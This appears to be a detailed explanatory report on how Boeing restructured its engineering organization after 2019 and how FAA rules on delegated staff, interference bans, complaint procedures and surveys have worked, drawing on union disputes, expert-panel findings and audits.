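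Engineers also advance to senior posts through their work on airplane programs. Howard McKenzie, who succeeded Hyslop in 2023, had been chief project engineer of the 777. Boeing announced that year that David Loffing was moving directly from chief engineer of the 777X program to chief engineer of Commercial Airplanes. An ambitious engineer therefore still has reason to stay on good terms with program leaders.

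In the old structure, any manager between the engineer and the head of Commercial Airplanes could have softened the finding or failed to pass it on. The new structure also lets the engineer report it outside the business unit, and specialists who work on other airplanes may see the calculation in a design review. Those specialists still depend on the program for test results and an honest account of how hard the fitting is to inspect.

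The chief engineer's weekly review of safety reports might not help with the 777X, because its procedure mainly covers problems with airplanes in service and no airline is flying the 777X yet.

The reorganization changes control over staff and budget the least, yet that control could decide whether the engineer's objection succeeds. Suppose the engineer needs two colleagues and 600 hours to confirm the estimate. The chief engineer's organization can find the colleagues, but the program probably has to pay for them. If the program manager says the money is needed for other certification work, the engineer may have to argue for a six-month delay from an unfinished calculation, and a preliminary objection is much easier to dismiss than a well-supported one.

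### A real dispute on the 777 and 787

A dispute that began in 2022 shows how a program might influence an engineer's appraisal even after the move. The engineers' union, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), made its account public in April 2024. Gates (2024) reported both sides in *Boeing retaliated against its own engineers working for FAA, union says*.

Boeing was fitting new avionics (electronic systems) to the 777 and 787. Two engineers who acted for the FAA cited 2013 FAA guidance and insisted that the company redo earlier engineering calculations. According to the union, managers objected that this would cost money and delay production. After six months the FAA backed the two engineers, and Boeing had to repeat the analysis.

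In mid-2023 both engineers received negative performance reviews, which the union said were identical. The union also said their manager admitted at a meeting that he had given the low ratings at the request of managers on the two airplane programs whose analysis the engineers had sent back. One engineer left Boeing. The other filed a complaint, and the union appealed his review.

Boeing denied retaliating. Its investigators interviewed more than a dozen witnesses and found no evidence of retaliation or interference. The company would not give the union, SPEEA, its report on the case, so the union filed a labor charge to obtain it (SPEEA, 2024). The FAA was investigating the allegations in April 2024.

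If the union's account is right, the engineers' own manager did not protect them and instead adopted the opinion of the people they had overruled. The managers who asked for the poor ratings may also have been engineers who ultimately reported to the same chief engineer. Moving all engineers into one function does not remove the conflict between those who prepare an analysis and those who check it.

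According to the union, Boeing's labor relations staff told the remaining engineer that his complaint did not meet the legal definition of retaliation. Even if that is correct, the reviews could still discourage other engineers from objecting. These two engineers also had more protection than most of their colleagues, since federal rules forbid interference with people doing work delegated by the FAA. Those rules would not protect the engineer in the hypothetical 777X case, who does not act for the FAA.

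### Design Practices and Technical Design Reviews

Boeing also introduced new ways of sharing and checking engineering work along with the new reporting line. In 2019 the board had asked for a formal program to collect old design data, best practices, lessons learned and reports on what had gone wrong. Boeing met much of this request in 2020 by introducing Design Practices, which record important technical knowledge in a standard form and are available to engineers throughout the company. By early April 2022 Boeing had approved 1,172 of them, according to its *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2022).

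In 2021 Boeing introduced Technical Design Reviews, in which experts question a team's design early, while it is still fairly cheap to change. At the end of that year it began projects to make the reviews more rigorous.

Both methods suit a company-wide engineering function. Program managers have little reason to spend their budgets writing down lessons for other programs, or to lend them their best people for reviews, but the chief engineer has a reason to do both. He also sees safety reports from every business unit, so he could turn a failure on one airplane into a design rule for the next.

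This might have helped with MCAS. Engineers could have had a written practice against letting one sensor control a system that moves the stabilizer, and reviewers from other programs could have asked why the safety documents did not reflect the software's extension to low speeds. But those reviewers would have needed to see the current design, and in the actual program, important details stayed in internal documents.

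Boeing's 2022 report gives no example of a design that changed because of a Design Practice, a Technical Design Review or the chief engineer's review of safety reports. The figure of 1,172 shows that engineers wrote a lot of guidance. Data on how often reviewers sent a design back, and what the program did next, would be more informative.

The methods were still in use in April 2026, when Boeing (2026) interviewed its chief technology officer, Lane Ballard. Ballard said that functional chief engineers and Technical Fellows, the company's senior specialists, make sure engineers use the methods. He credited these experts with reducing program risk, improving engineering quality and bringing products to market faster, but did not describe any design they had changed.

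The avionics dispute is the clearest public example since 2019 of engineers making Boeing redo technical work against a program's wishes. They used authority delegated by the FAA and had its support. The public accounts do not credit a Design Practice or a design review, or say whether the new analysis changed the airplanes.

### Pilots and human factors

Giving the chief engineer more authority does not necessarily give more influence to people outside engineering. Pilots are the most important example, because Boeing's assumptions about how quickly they would react were central to the failure of the 737 MAX.

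Employees told the FAA's expert panel that pilots' views did not reach Boeing's highest decision-making meetings directly or consistently when no pilot had a seat there. Some thought that whether pilots were heard depended on who the executives were at the time. Interviewees were also concerned that the chief pilot's position carried less authority than the chief engineer's. These interviews are evidence of what employees experienced, not of how many decisions went wrong.

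The panel also checked Boeing's written procedures and could not find one that ensured the company would properly address pilots' safety concerns regardless of who was in charge. It recommended giving the top pilot enough authority to be heard on flight safety, training and human factors. It also recommended a formal process requiring managers at the appropriate level to answer every safety concern that flight and test crews raise, with the whole exchange available to the FAA on request.

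Under such a process, a test pilot who doubted that airline crews could recognize a fault in time would get a written answer. The pilot still could not block the design, but executives would find it harder to claim later that they had not known about the concern.

Human factors is the study of how people notice, understand and respond to what a machine does. The panel wrote that Boeing's human factors work on cockpits was the "gold standard" when it developed the 757 and 767. Human factors specialists, pilots, engineers and product support staff worked closely together in the Seattle area. The discipline then lost influence as Boeing reorganized, decentralized, cut staff and moved its headquarters.

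Boeing's history with human factors shows that a reorganization can scatter a group of specialists without anyone deciding that their subject is unimportant. It also supports the 2019 change, because a central engineering function is a natural place to rebuild a discipline that individual programs have neglected. Senior leaders told the panel they intended to make human factors a separate, high-priority discipline. In February 2024, more than four years after the realignment, Boeing was still rebuilding it, and the panel urged the company to speed up.

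In 2019, Boeing's board recommended working with airlines to re-examine assumptions about cockpit design and future pilots. The aerospace analyst Michel Merluzeau told FlightGlobal that he hoped Boeing would consult smaller airlines, whose pilots may have less experience on the 737, as well as its traditional customers. This work needs people inside Boeing who can turn what airlines say into design requirements, which human factors specialists are trained to do.

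### The structure in 2026

The chief engineer's organization has kept growing, from 57,000 engineers when McKenzie took over in March 2023 to more than 64,000 by early 2026, according to Boeing's *Executive Biography of Howard McKenzie*. The biography also describes him as responsible for the design, development, test and certification of Boeing's products.

No public evidence suggests that Boeing has returned engineers to the control of the business units, though small transfers might not show up in the totals. Some engineers may also work much as they did before. The expert panel found that some of the engineers who act for the FAA had a new supervisor mainly in name.

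In March 2026, Boeing created an expanded Engineering and Technology Innovation group under Ballard (Boeing, 2026). It combines the company's technology teams with the office of the functional chief engineers, which Hyslop's deputy had led. Boeing said engineers would work more closely with innovators and deepen their skills.

The 2026 group brings together the people who set technical standards and those who develop new technology. The standard setters may learn about new methods earlier, which should help them write good standards. But everyone in the group will report to a leader whose goals include faster production. Ballard, who once ran the 787 program, told Boeing's interviewer that the group was developing technology for a commercial production system with far higher output than the company has ever achieved. He also described the functional chief engineers as connecting "technical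 excellence to business execution". In 2019 the board wanted a separate leader to handle technology so that the chief engineer could focus on engineering. The new group partly recombines those two jobs, one level down.

In October 2026 Boeing chose Doug Ackerman, its vice president of quality and a former 777 engineering leader, to review how the company certifies airplanes, with its next airliner in mind. If his review changes who prepares and checks certification work, it could shift authority between engineering and the airplane programs, though Airways reported no plan to move engineers.

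### The engineers' union

SPEEA represents only part of the engineering function. Boeing's *SPEEA Contract Negotiations Media Fact Sheet* lists 12,696 engineers and scientists in the union's professional unit at Boeing in 2026, about a fifth of the number McKenzie leads. Most work around Seattle, where Boeing has traditionally designed its airliners.

Relations improved at first. In February 2020 Hyslop assured employees in a memo that "Boeing is an engineering company". Ray Goforth, the union's executive director, told Catchpole that the company's "reflexive anti-union hostility" had been largely absent from the latest contract talks. Neither he nor Leon Grunberg, a professor who has studied Boeing's workplace culture, ruled out that the friendlier attitude would end once the company recovered.

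By April 2024 the union was much more critical. *Status report* (Plunkett and Anderson, 2024), an internal memo, said that employees were still complaining of retaliation for raising safety concerns, and that Boeing had declined to sign a letter protecting them. The union had proposed a safety reporting program run jointly with Boeing and the FAA, and said that Boeing's counterproposal would severely restrict the program and limit outside oversight.

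The memo contains no objection to engineers reporting to the chief engineer. It focuses more on decisions that the new reporting line largely did not affect, such as where Boeing puts work and whether it replaces experienced staff. The union said that over ten years Boeing had relocated or eliminated more than 60 percent of the union-represented jobs for manufacturing planners, who write the instructions for building airplanes. It also accused the company of laying off pilots and instructors and replacing them with contractors. In March 2024 an administrative law judge found that Boeing had punished a group of training pilots in 2020 for their union activity.

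The union has an interest in keeping these jobs, so its claims about safety need support from elsewhere. The FAA's expert panel provided some when it found that Boeing relied on dispersed engineering expertise without consistently checking whether it had enough. The panel also partly blamed decentralization for the decline of human factors, but it did not adopt the union's view that Boeing's efforts to contain its unions were the cause.

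The disagreement over where engineers work has continued. When Boeing announced that it would move the remaining 787 engineering work to South Carolina, Goforth said the company had told the union only a day earlier to expect no such decisions. His complaint appears in *Union Says Boeing Violated Contract; Seeks ‘No Layoff’ Guarantee for 787 Engineers*, published by IFPTE, SPEEA's parent union.

The engineering function also represents management, as it did in the 2026 contract talks, when Boeing's spokesman was Ben Nimmergut, the functional chief engineer for production engineering. An engineer with a complaint about pay or a poor review may therefore find that the chief engineer's organization represents the company in the dispute.

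The engineers have considerable power as a group. In September 2026, Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told investors that a strike would essentially shut down the 777 certification program until they returned (Johnsson, *Boeing tightens its belt as crucial SPEEA contract vote looms*, 2026). After rejecting an earlier offer, union members approved four-year contracts on October 1 with an immediate 10 percent raise (KIRO 7, *SPEEA members approve Boeing contracts with 10% raises after rejecting earlier offer*, 2026).

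## Rules and reporting lines for staff who act for the FAA

Most of the engineers Boeing reassigned in 2019 work only for Boeing, but more than 1,000 people at the company also make findings, witness tests or inspect parts on behalf of the FAA. Boeing changed the management of this group in several steps between 2019 and 2023, while Congress and the FAA tightened the rules on how the company may treat its members.

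### One delegated organization instead of two

From 2009, Boeing had two ODAs, one for Commercial Airplanes and one for Defense, Space and Security. In 2019 the FAA approved combining them into a single system, according to the FAA's expert panel. Boeing put the combined ODA under Product and Services Safety that year. The ODA now had one company-wide administration outside the business units, though the merger did not in itself give any unit member a new boss. Boeing also opened an internal reporting website, Speak Up, in 2019 and later told unit members they could use it to report undue pressure.

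In 2021 Boeing also separated the ODA's administrators from the design engineers, though the chief engineer still oversaw both groups and could settle disputes between them.

That task has probably passed to the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, now that the safety chief reports directly to him (AviTrader, 2025).

In 2023, Boeing completed, on paper, the move of engineering unit members to supervisors who led engineering disciplines. Members could expect to notice this change most. Boeing had earlier described putting leaders with "deep regulatory knowledge" in positions to support unit members and speak up for them.

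Boeing was slower to change its instructions. The FAA's expert panel found no written procedure explaining how engineers would do their work under the new structure. The existing documents still described the old one, so an engineer who followed them would have gone to the wrong manager. The panel asked Boeing to update the procedures, give the FAA a timeline, and find a way to measure whether the new structure was working.

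The panel discussed new supervisors only for engineering unit members. But the unit also includes inspectors who check that parts conform to the approved design, and the panel reported that unit members worked in both Commercial Airplanes and the engineering function. Some inspectors therefore probably still had supervisors in the business unit whose airplanes they inspected.

### The ombudsperson

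Boeing set up its ODA ombudsperson program in 2022. Boeing said unit members could bring any work-related concern, not only complaints of interference, to the ombudsperson, a neutral adviser. For example, a unit member who gets less interesting assignments after arguing with people on an airplane program may not know whether anyone has broken a rule. The ombudsperson can help her decide what to do.

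Boeing did not, however, describe the ombudsperson as having the power to investigate a manager, change an appraisal or overrule a decision. Reporting interference to the ombudsperson may not satisfy the law, which requires unit members to report it to the office the company has designated.

### The ban on interference

Section 183.57 of the federal aviation regulations requires Boeing to protect the unit members who act for the FAA from interference and conflicting duties. The section places this duty on the company and sets no penalty for a manager who pressures them.

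Congress made managers personally liable through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020. The ban, now section 44742 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, applies to any supervisory employee of an ODA holder that makes transport category airplanes, the class that includes airliners.

This section of the law applies to executives from other programs as well as to the unit member's own boss. This matters because many respondents to Boeing's 2016 survey had experienced pressure from outside their direct reporting line. The section does not apply to colleagues with no supervisory role, but part 183 would still require Boeing to stop their interference.

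A manager who violates section 44742 faces a civil penalty for each violation, in an amount set under the general penalty provision for aviation violations, section 46301(a)(1). Under the FAA's *Updated Policy on Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Holder Interference* (2024), the agency can fine the company that holds the ODA for interference, and can also suspend or terminate the ODA.

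Congress defined interference in two ways:

- "blatant or egregious" statements or behavior, such as harassment or threats, that a reasonable person would conclude was meant to improperly influence a unit member's work
- other duties that conflict with the delegated work

The second part applies even when a supervisor doesn't intend to influence anybody. A supervisor who asks a unit member both to help the program meet its certification date and to judge whether the program has complied may create a conflict. Boeing had identified this problem in 2016 but left individual managers to solve it.

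The first part of the law's definition of interference is narrow because it covers only "blatant or egregious" conduct, and a manager can influence someone quietly. The FAA's 2024 policy is broader because it omits those words when it summarizes the law and counts reprisal as interference. Its examples include changing a unit member's pay, duties, work location or employment status because she reported interference or considered doing so.

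### Who may become a unit member

The 2020 act also required FAA approval, starting January 1, 2022, for each new unit member at a company that designs aircraft, engines, propellers or other aviation equipment. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* gives the agency 30 days to decide and forbids it to hand the decision back to the company.

Candidates must be technically proficient, know the relevant rules, have good moral character, and have no recent record of serious enforcement action. Congress also ordered the FAA to check existing unit members at airliner manufacturers against the new minimum qualifications. The FAA can let a company use a candidate for up to 30 days while it considers the application. If the FAA then rejects the candidate, it must review every delegated decision that person made.

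This makes it harder for a company to fill the unit with people who are unqualified or have a poor record. But Boeing still selects the candidates, and the FAA cannot easily tell when a qualified engineer is unusually eager to please a program's managers.

The FAA may withdraw a unit member's approval at any time for any reason it considers appropriate. The member can appeal within the agency, but no court can review the decision. Boeing can also remove unit members, following procedures in the FAA-approved manual, but removing someone for reporting interference would be reprisal.

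In October 2021, the FAA issued a policy on assigning its own advisers to engineering and flight-test unit members at Boeing and two engine makers, General Electric and Pratt & Whitney. An adviser gives a unit member another source of support, from outside the company. The FAA's *Crosswalk*, a guide to what became of its older policies, lists this one as part of the agency's current order on delegation.

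### The FAA's current order

The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization Procedures* (2025), or Order 8100.15C, contains the detailed instructions for companies and FAA staff. The agency issued it on October 1, 2025, to replace a 2013 version. The order includes most of the contents of the temporary notices that the FAA had used to handle interference since September 2022.

The Interference Review Team, an FAA group that checks the outcomes of companies' interference complaints, continues under its own separate notice, according to the FAA's *ODA Webinar Presentation*.

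The new order may not yet be fully in force inside Boeing. According to the FAA's *Questions and Answers (Q&A)* (2025), companies had 12 months from the order's effective date to submit revised procedures manuals, and the FAA has 15 months from that date to approve them. If the order took effect on the day of issue, Boeing's manual was due by October 1, 2026, and the FAA has until about January 1, 2027, to approve it. A company that misses its deadline may temporarily lose its authorization, although the FAA can grant an extension.

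Under the order, the FAA also dropped its requirement for a regular large audit of companies and now spreads checks over one to four years, depending on the risk it sees in each company. To assess that risk, it considers the number and complexity of the company's authorizations, its past performance, and its culture. This should let the FAA pay more attention to a company with a poor record, if the assessors recognize the warning signs.

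The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2026) summarizes the order's requirements for independence. The guide is mainly for companies that will test pilots and mechanics, but these requirements come from chapters that apply to all ODA holders. Each unit member must have enough authority and time to do the delegated work, and must take training on interference. The time requirement addresses the complaints about workload in Boeing's 2016 survey.

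### A hypothetical refusal

The hypothetical 777X wing fitting shows how the rules work together. Suppose the program wants to rely on inspections to catch cracks instead of designing a stronger part, and the FAA has delegated the finding of compliance to Boeing's unit. The responsible unit member, a metal fatigue specialist, refuses to make the finding because the program has not shown that mechanics would notice a crack in time.

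The program's engineers and the program manager may call a unit member, send her more data and argue with her. The manager has a legitimate reason to ask what evidence would satisfy her. She may suggest a better test without giving up her independence, and the FAA's expert panel wanted Boeing to make sure its employees understood that unit members could help in this way. Nobody may threaten or harass her, or give her duties that conflict with her decision.

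Unit members may call the FAA directly, for any purpose. Under the FAA's 2024 policy, Boeing may not forbid these calls, though it may have a preferred procedure for getting advice inside the company. It may also ask members to share what they learn so that others in the unit receive the same guidance. This is an improvement on the MAX years, when Boeing's guidelines allowed direct contact only on certain technical matters.

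In a technical dispute, the program can do more work to change her mind. It might build a full-size model of the wing section, make small cracks in the fitting, and record how many of the cracks mechanics find. If she still isn't satisfied, either side can go to the ODA administrator, the Boeing employee responsible for making sure the unit follows FAA rules.

The administrator can explain the procedures or bring in another specialist. But if he gave the finding to a second unit member because he expected that member to say yes, that would be "shopping", which Boeing counts as undue pressure.

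The dispute next goes to the Organization Management Team, the FAA staff who oversee Boeing's ODA. The unit member can contact them earlier, and should if the dispute is about what a rule means. The FAA can interpret the rule, ask for more evidence, or take back the finding and make it itself. If it agrees with the program, the fitting can go ahead despite her refusal. That would not necessarily be improper, because she acts on the FAA's authority.

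But the program may also take a dispute with the unit member directly to FAA managers. FAA employees told the FAA's expert panel of cases in which Boeing had reached agreements with FAA managers that overruled both the oversight team and the unit member, without consulting either. Boeing's reporting lines cannot protect the unit member from being overruled this way. The panel recommended that FAA managers consult the oversight team before deciding such disputes, but did not ask them to consult the unit member.

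Suppose the deputy program manager tells her she will never work on another new airplane if the fitting delays certification. She must promptly report this threat as interference to the office Boeing has designated. She may also tell the oversight team or call the FAA's hotline, and a colleague who overheard the conversation can report it too.

Under the 2024 policy, the complaint then goes through these steps:

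| Step | Who does it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the FAA about the complaint | Boeing | 2 business days after learning of it |
| Investigate | Boeing's ODA administrator | 30 days from the report |
| Send the results to the FAA | Boeing | 15 days |
| Propose accepting or rejecting them | FAA oversight team | 30 days |
| Review that proposal | FAA Interference Review Team | 30 days |
| Give Boeing the FAA's decision | FAA oversight team | 15 days |

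If everyone uses all the time allowed, the unit member waits 120 days for an answer, and Boeing can ask the FAA for more time. If the FAA rejects Boeing's conclusion, the two sides may need to meet again. During this time, the program still has no certificate, and she may be working with the man who threatened her. The procedure does not cancel her refusal while the investigation continues.

Boeing is the first to investigate an allegation that one of its own managers interfered with staff who act for the FAA. The FAA created the Interference Review Team to make sure the facts support a company's finding of no interference. This is a useful check on the cases where Boeing has the strongest reason to be lenient. But the reviewers begin with evidence that Boeing collected, so they may miss a witness whom Boeing did not interview. The FAA can do its own investigation, but this procedure does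 not require one.

If the investigation confirms the threat, Boeing must find out why it happened, determine whether the cause is systemic, and correct it. The FAA can seek a civil penalty against the deputy program manager.

### What her supervisor can still do

The case is harder if nobody threatens her. Suppose the unit member refuses to make the finding, the program redesigns the fitting, and everyone stays polite. At the end of the year, her supervisor calls her inflexible in a mediocre appraisal, and she gets a smaller raise.

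The supervisor of an engineer who acts for the FAA no longer works for the airplane program, but he may still ask people in the program what they thought of her. The FAA's expert panel concluded that Boeing's restructuring had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but had not removed them. It singled out salary and the furlough rankings that help determine who must stop work when the company cuts back.

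The law may not help her much. A mediocre appraisal is not "blatant or egregious", and the FAA's examples of reprisal concern people who report interference or consider reporting it, while she only refused to approve a part. She could argue that her supervisor was punishing her to influence her next decision, or that Boeing had failed in its wider duty under part 183, but she would need evidence of why he gave her the rating. The union says the engineer who complained in the 777 and 787 avionics dispute faced a similar obstacle.

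Congress or the FAA could state explicitly that punishing a unit member for a delegated decision is reprisal, even if she has not complained about anything. It would still be hard to prove that the decision was the reason for the punishment, but a company could no longer argue that she was unprotected because she had made no complaint.

An engineer's company supervisor may also help judge her delegated work. Boeing must audit each unit member's performance every year, and the panel found that its audits of engineers involved their company supervisors. The panel asked Boeing and the FAA to consider excluding people outside the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) from these audits. Under the FAA's 2026 guide, an auditor who evaluates a unit member performing a delegated function must now be authorized to perform that function too. A supervisor without that authorization could not be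 the auditor, although the guide does not rule out asking for the supervisor's opinion.

The company must also survey every unit member anonymously once a year about interference that nobody has reported. The survey might reveal that several engineers under one manager have had the same experience. The FAA's first two notices on interference required a full investigation of anonymous answers, but the FAA removed that requirement in 2024, calling it an error. The change is understandable, because a complaint is difficult to investigate without knowing who made it, but it gives frightened unit members less reason to answer.

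### Ackerman's certification review

Boeing may soon change this system again, depending on Doug Ackerman's review of how the company certifies airplanes. On October 1, 2026, Airways, citing FlightGlobal, reported that Kelly Ortberg wanted him to help "shape a future-state certification model". The report does not mention unit members, their supervisors or the ODA, and no list of the questions Ackerman will consider is public.

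Boeing wants faster approvals, and Ortberg acknowledged that this requires the company to work better with the FAA, as Broderick, Norris and Anselmo reported in *Boeing Working To Improve Certification Process, Ortberg Says*. Three days before the news of the review, the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, said the agency would not certify the 737-10, the largest MAX model, until Boeing resolved a problem with its navigation software. Boeing had already finished 976 test flights.

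Ackerman joined Boeing in 1990 and, as a chief engineer on the 777, oversaw the organizations responsible for the airplane's safety, certification and performance. He became head of quality in Boeing's commercial aircraft division in late 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Names New Head of Quality for Commercial Aircraft Unit* (2024). If he still holds that post, an executive from the business unit that needs the approvals is leading the review of how Boeing gets its airplanes approved. That is a little surprising, because Boeing has been moving the management of delegated staff out of that unit since 2019, though leading a review gives him no authority over the delegated staff's findings.

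He could recommend changes that Boeing can make largely by itself. For example, programs could consult unit members earlier, or a separate group of engineers could prepare the showings of compliance so that unit members never judge their own work. Such changes could speed up approvals and strengthen independence. He could also recommend that Boeing ask the FAA to delegate more, which would save time but give the unit more decisions under schedule pressure.

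The FAA would decide on any such request, and it has recently been willing to return some authority. In July 2026, it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 airplanes (FAA, 2026). But only Congress could remove the ban on interference or the requirement that the FAA approve each new unit member.

Under section 183.55 of the eCFR, if a change in organizational structure or personnel may affect the unit's ability to perform a function, unit members must stop performing that function until the FAA approves the change.

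## What surveys, interviews and audits found about delegated staff

By 2021, a central safety organization at Boeing was administering the company's delegated work, and Congress had banned supervisors from interfering with unit members. That May, the FAA began asking some unit members whether they could work independently.

### The FAA's interviews in 2021

The FAA interviewed 32 Boeing employees between May and July, an agency spokeswoman told Stars and Stripes (2021). Ian Won, the acting manager of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing, sent the company the results in a letter dated August 19. Levin, in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*, reported that 35 percent of the employees, or about 11 people, had brought up conflicts of interest or a lack of independence.

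News reports on the letter do not explain how the FAA chose its 32 unit members from the roughly 1,400 Boeing then had. Even if it chose them at random, the share of all unit members with such concerns could have been anywhere from about 20 to 50 percent.

One employee described having to sit down with a manager and explain a refusal to approve something, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates safety culture at Boeing after complaints from engineers raise concern*. The employee also indicated that the company had shopped around for another unit member, a practice included in Boeing's own definition of undue pressure. Another employee described a corporate culture in which unit members were "supposed to be a rubber stamp". A third told the FAA that pressure from design engineers "happens all the time".

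The comment about design engineers raises doubts about the 2019 reorganization, because those engineers had reported to the company's chief engineer for almost two years when the comment was made.

Won also wrote that Boeing's organizational structure strongly influenced how unit members were appointed, managed and allowed to work, and that it left "ample opportunity for interference rather than independence". At that point Boeing had centralized ODA administration but had not finished giving engineering unit members new supervisors. The interviews are therefore evidence that central administration alone was not enough.

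Boeing said it had referred the findings for internal review and reminded managers to respect unit members' independence. It also supported Won's plan to survey all 1,400 unit members anonymously. The following spring, Boeing commissioned its own large survey, and the FAA helped with the questions. This survey may have replaced the one Won had planned.

### Boeing's survey in 2022

Boeing hired Integrity Lab, a company that studies corporate culture, to run the survey. In May 2022 Integrity Lab sent 26 questions to about 1,000 unit members, and 71 percent responded. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* reported that 13.9 percent had encountered or perceived interference, compared with 40.1 percent in an internal Boeing survey in 2019. The share worried about retaliation for reporting interference fell from 37.1 to 24.1 percent.

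About half of the respondents thought interference was becoming less of a problem, and 5.6 percent thought it was getting worse. The rest had seen no change.

Eugene Soltes, the Harvard Business School professor who founded Integrity Lab, told Gates in *Boeing reports safety oversight improved, though some engineers remain wary* that about 20 percent of employees typically report fear of retaliation in similar surveys of large multinational companies. He also said that those who saw interference as a problem at Boeing mostly cited past examples, which he interpreted as "lingering doubt" among veteran engineers.

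Mike Dostert, a recently retired FAA safety engineer who had worked with Boeing's unit members, called the result terrible and said that nobody should fear retaliation. His standard suits this group better than Soltes's because unit members must be willing to refuse their employer an approval it needs, which most employees of a multinational company never have to do. If a quarter of unit members are afraid to report interference, the company may not hear about the cases it most needs to correct.

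The decline in fear also looks smaller over a longer period. In Boeing's 2016 survey, taken while the MAX was being certified, 29 percent were concerned about the consequences of reporting pressure. If the questions were similar, fear rose by 2019 and then fell to only about five points below its 2016 level.

### How the expert panel worked

The most thorough outside review began in March 2023, when the FAA convened the expert panel that Congress had required. Its 24 members came from NASA, the FAA, airlines, other aerospace manufacturers, labor unions, universities and a law firm. Some had a stake in the conclusions, though their interests differed. They included Richard Plunkett of the engineers' union, SPEEA; Jon Holden, who led the machinists' union at Boeing; and Jim Phoenix, who managed the FAA office that oversaw Boeing's certification work.

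The panel divided the work among three teams:

- One team analyzed more than 100 policies and procedures.
- Another studied responses to seven surveys by Boeing and the two unions, sorting them into positive and negative.
- The third interviewed more than 250 people at Boeing and the FAA, for at least an hour each, over 11 weeks. At Boeing they ranged from line workers to senior executives and a board member.

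This gave the panel a much broader view than the FAA had in 2021. The panel could compare what a procedure required with what employees said they did, and could hear both Boeing's and the FAA's sides of a dispute.

The published evidence is hard to check. The panel's confidentiality agreements prevented members from using assistants to gather evidence or publishing proprietary information. The panel did not publish how many unit members it interviewed or how many described each problem, so readers cannot tell whether "some" means a few people or many.

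Some interviewees said that Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand. Several panelists also thought that employees treated the interviews as an audit. Any who did may have been cautious about criticizing their managers and so underreported interference.

### The panel's mixed verdict

In February 2024 the panel credited Boeing with reducing the opportunities for retaliation and thought the company was communicating effectively that unit members were independent. Boeing gave them enough facilities, equipment and support staff to do the delegated work.

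But the panel believed that supervisors' remaining power over salaries and furlough rankings affected how well unit members could do that work. Some unit members said their leaders had begun to treat them differently or that their assignments had changed without their asking. The panel also saw a risk that people whose decisions went against the company would have limited career growth.

Some engineers still reported to their old supervisors in practice, so nobody could judge the new structure from those engineers' experience. The panel also questioned supervisors' role in the annual audits of delegated work.

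The FAA also caused problems. In some cases its managers had overruled unit members without consulting them. The panel also heard that FAA staff had asked unit members about matters outside their delegated work, such as Boeing's control of suppliers. Unit members who answered would be reporting on their employer without the authority that protects them when they make findings. The panel told the FAA to stop pressing for such information.

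Boeing's efforts to prevent interference may also have discouraged technical discussion. Some employees hesitated to discuss compliance with unit members, and some interviewees said people had perceived contentious technical discussions as interference. Engineers need to argue about difficult designs. If they avoid unit members until their analysis is finished, the members may discover an error only when it is expensive to correct.

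Unit members outside Renton and Everett, Boeing's main airliner sites near Seattle, felt less supported by the ODA's managers, and some engineers outside Washington state felt isolated when making decisions. A unit member at a distant site may have a supervisor with no connection to the airplane program while working all day with people who need her signature.

The panel was also worried about the loss of experienced staff. Many senior people had left or retired during the pandemic, and interviewees said Boeing was not replacing them quickly enough. The remaining experts had to perform more delegated functions, which left them less time to train others. Boeing had introduced incentive pay to attract and keep unit members, but the panel did not think the company was doing enough. The FAA had a similar problem among the staff who oversaw the ODA.

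A shortage of experts can weaken independence even if every manager behaves well. An inexperienced engineer may not recognize an inadequate analysis, or may lack the confidence to reject one by a senior colleague. If only a few people are qualified to make a particular finding, each refusal also delays more work and attracts more attention from the programs.

### Boeing's missing measures

The panel asked Boeing for metrics showing whether its efforts to strengthen the ODA were working, but Boeing supplied none. The panel concluded that the company was not actively monitoring the results, and said it could not determine what tangible effect those efforts had.

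This is surprising, because Boeing had published figures on perceived interference in August 2022 and the panel reviewed company surveys. The panel did not explain the apparent contradiction. A likely explanation is that the survey measured unit members' perceptions in general but did not link them to any particular reform. If perceived interference falls after a company changes supervisors, training and complaint procedures, readers cannot tell from the total which change helped.

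Boeing could have tracked more specific outcomes. It could have compared the raises and promotions of unit members who had refused to make findings with those of similar colleagues who had not. It could also have counted how often a program asked for a different unit member after a refusal. The results would need careful interpretation, since an engineer might receive a poor rating for good reasons, but they would help test for the danger the panel had identified.

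The panel had good reasons to think the new structure left fewer opportunities for retaliation, because fewer supervisors now depended on an airplane program, but it had no figures showing that retaliation had become less common. The lack of such figures limits both this favorable conclusion and the panel's criticism.

### The union's complaint about two performance reviews

Two months after the panel reported, SPEEA publicized the case of the two unit members who had received poor performance reviews after making Boeing redo its avionics calculations for the 777 and 787.

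Boeing called the allegations unsubstantiated, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. According to SPEEA, the company closed the complaint on the ground that the case did not legally count as interference or retaliation.

On April 18, 2024, the union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that handles such disputes, seeking Boeing's report on the case. No public result is known for that charge, the appeal of the poor review or the FAA's own investigation.

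Both sides had a stake in the dispute, and the evidence that could settle it is in that report. Plunkett, who had sat on the expert panel, also spoke for SPEEA about the case, so the union's complaint and the panel's findings are not completely independent.

The timing makes it difficult to blame either the old or the new structure. The technical dispute began under the old one, and the poor reviews came in the year Boeing finished the formal reassignment of engineers to new supervisors. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the manager who gave the ratings was one of the new supervisors. The case is therefore a reason for concern about the power of appraisals, but it is not evidence of how the finished structure works.

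### What happened to 34 allegations

The US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General examined formal complaints of undue pressure as part of a wider audit of Boeing's production, and reported the results in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024). From July 2022 to August 2024, its auditors reviewed FAA records and letters and interviewed officials, Boeing representatives, SPEEA and people who had complained.

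Of the 34 allegations Boeing had reported to the FAA, the agency had closed only 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been under review for an average of more than 454 days, including two for over two years.

Boeing and the FAA both caused delays. Until Boeing updated its procedures in June 2023, it took almost six months on average to notify the FAA of an allegation. Afterward it did so within seven days, but it still left out details the FAA needed to accept or reject Boeing's conclusions, so officials had to request them in writing.

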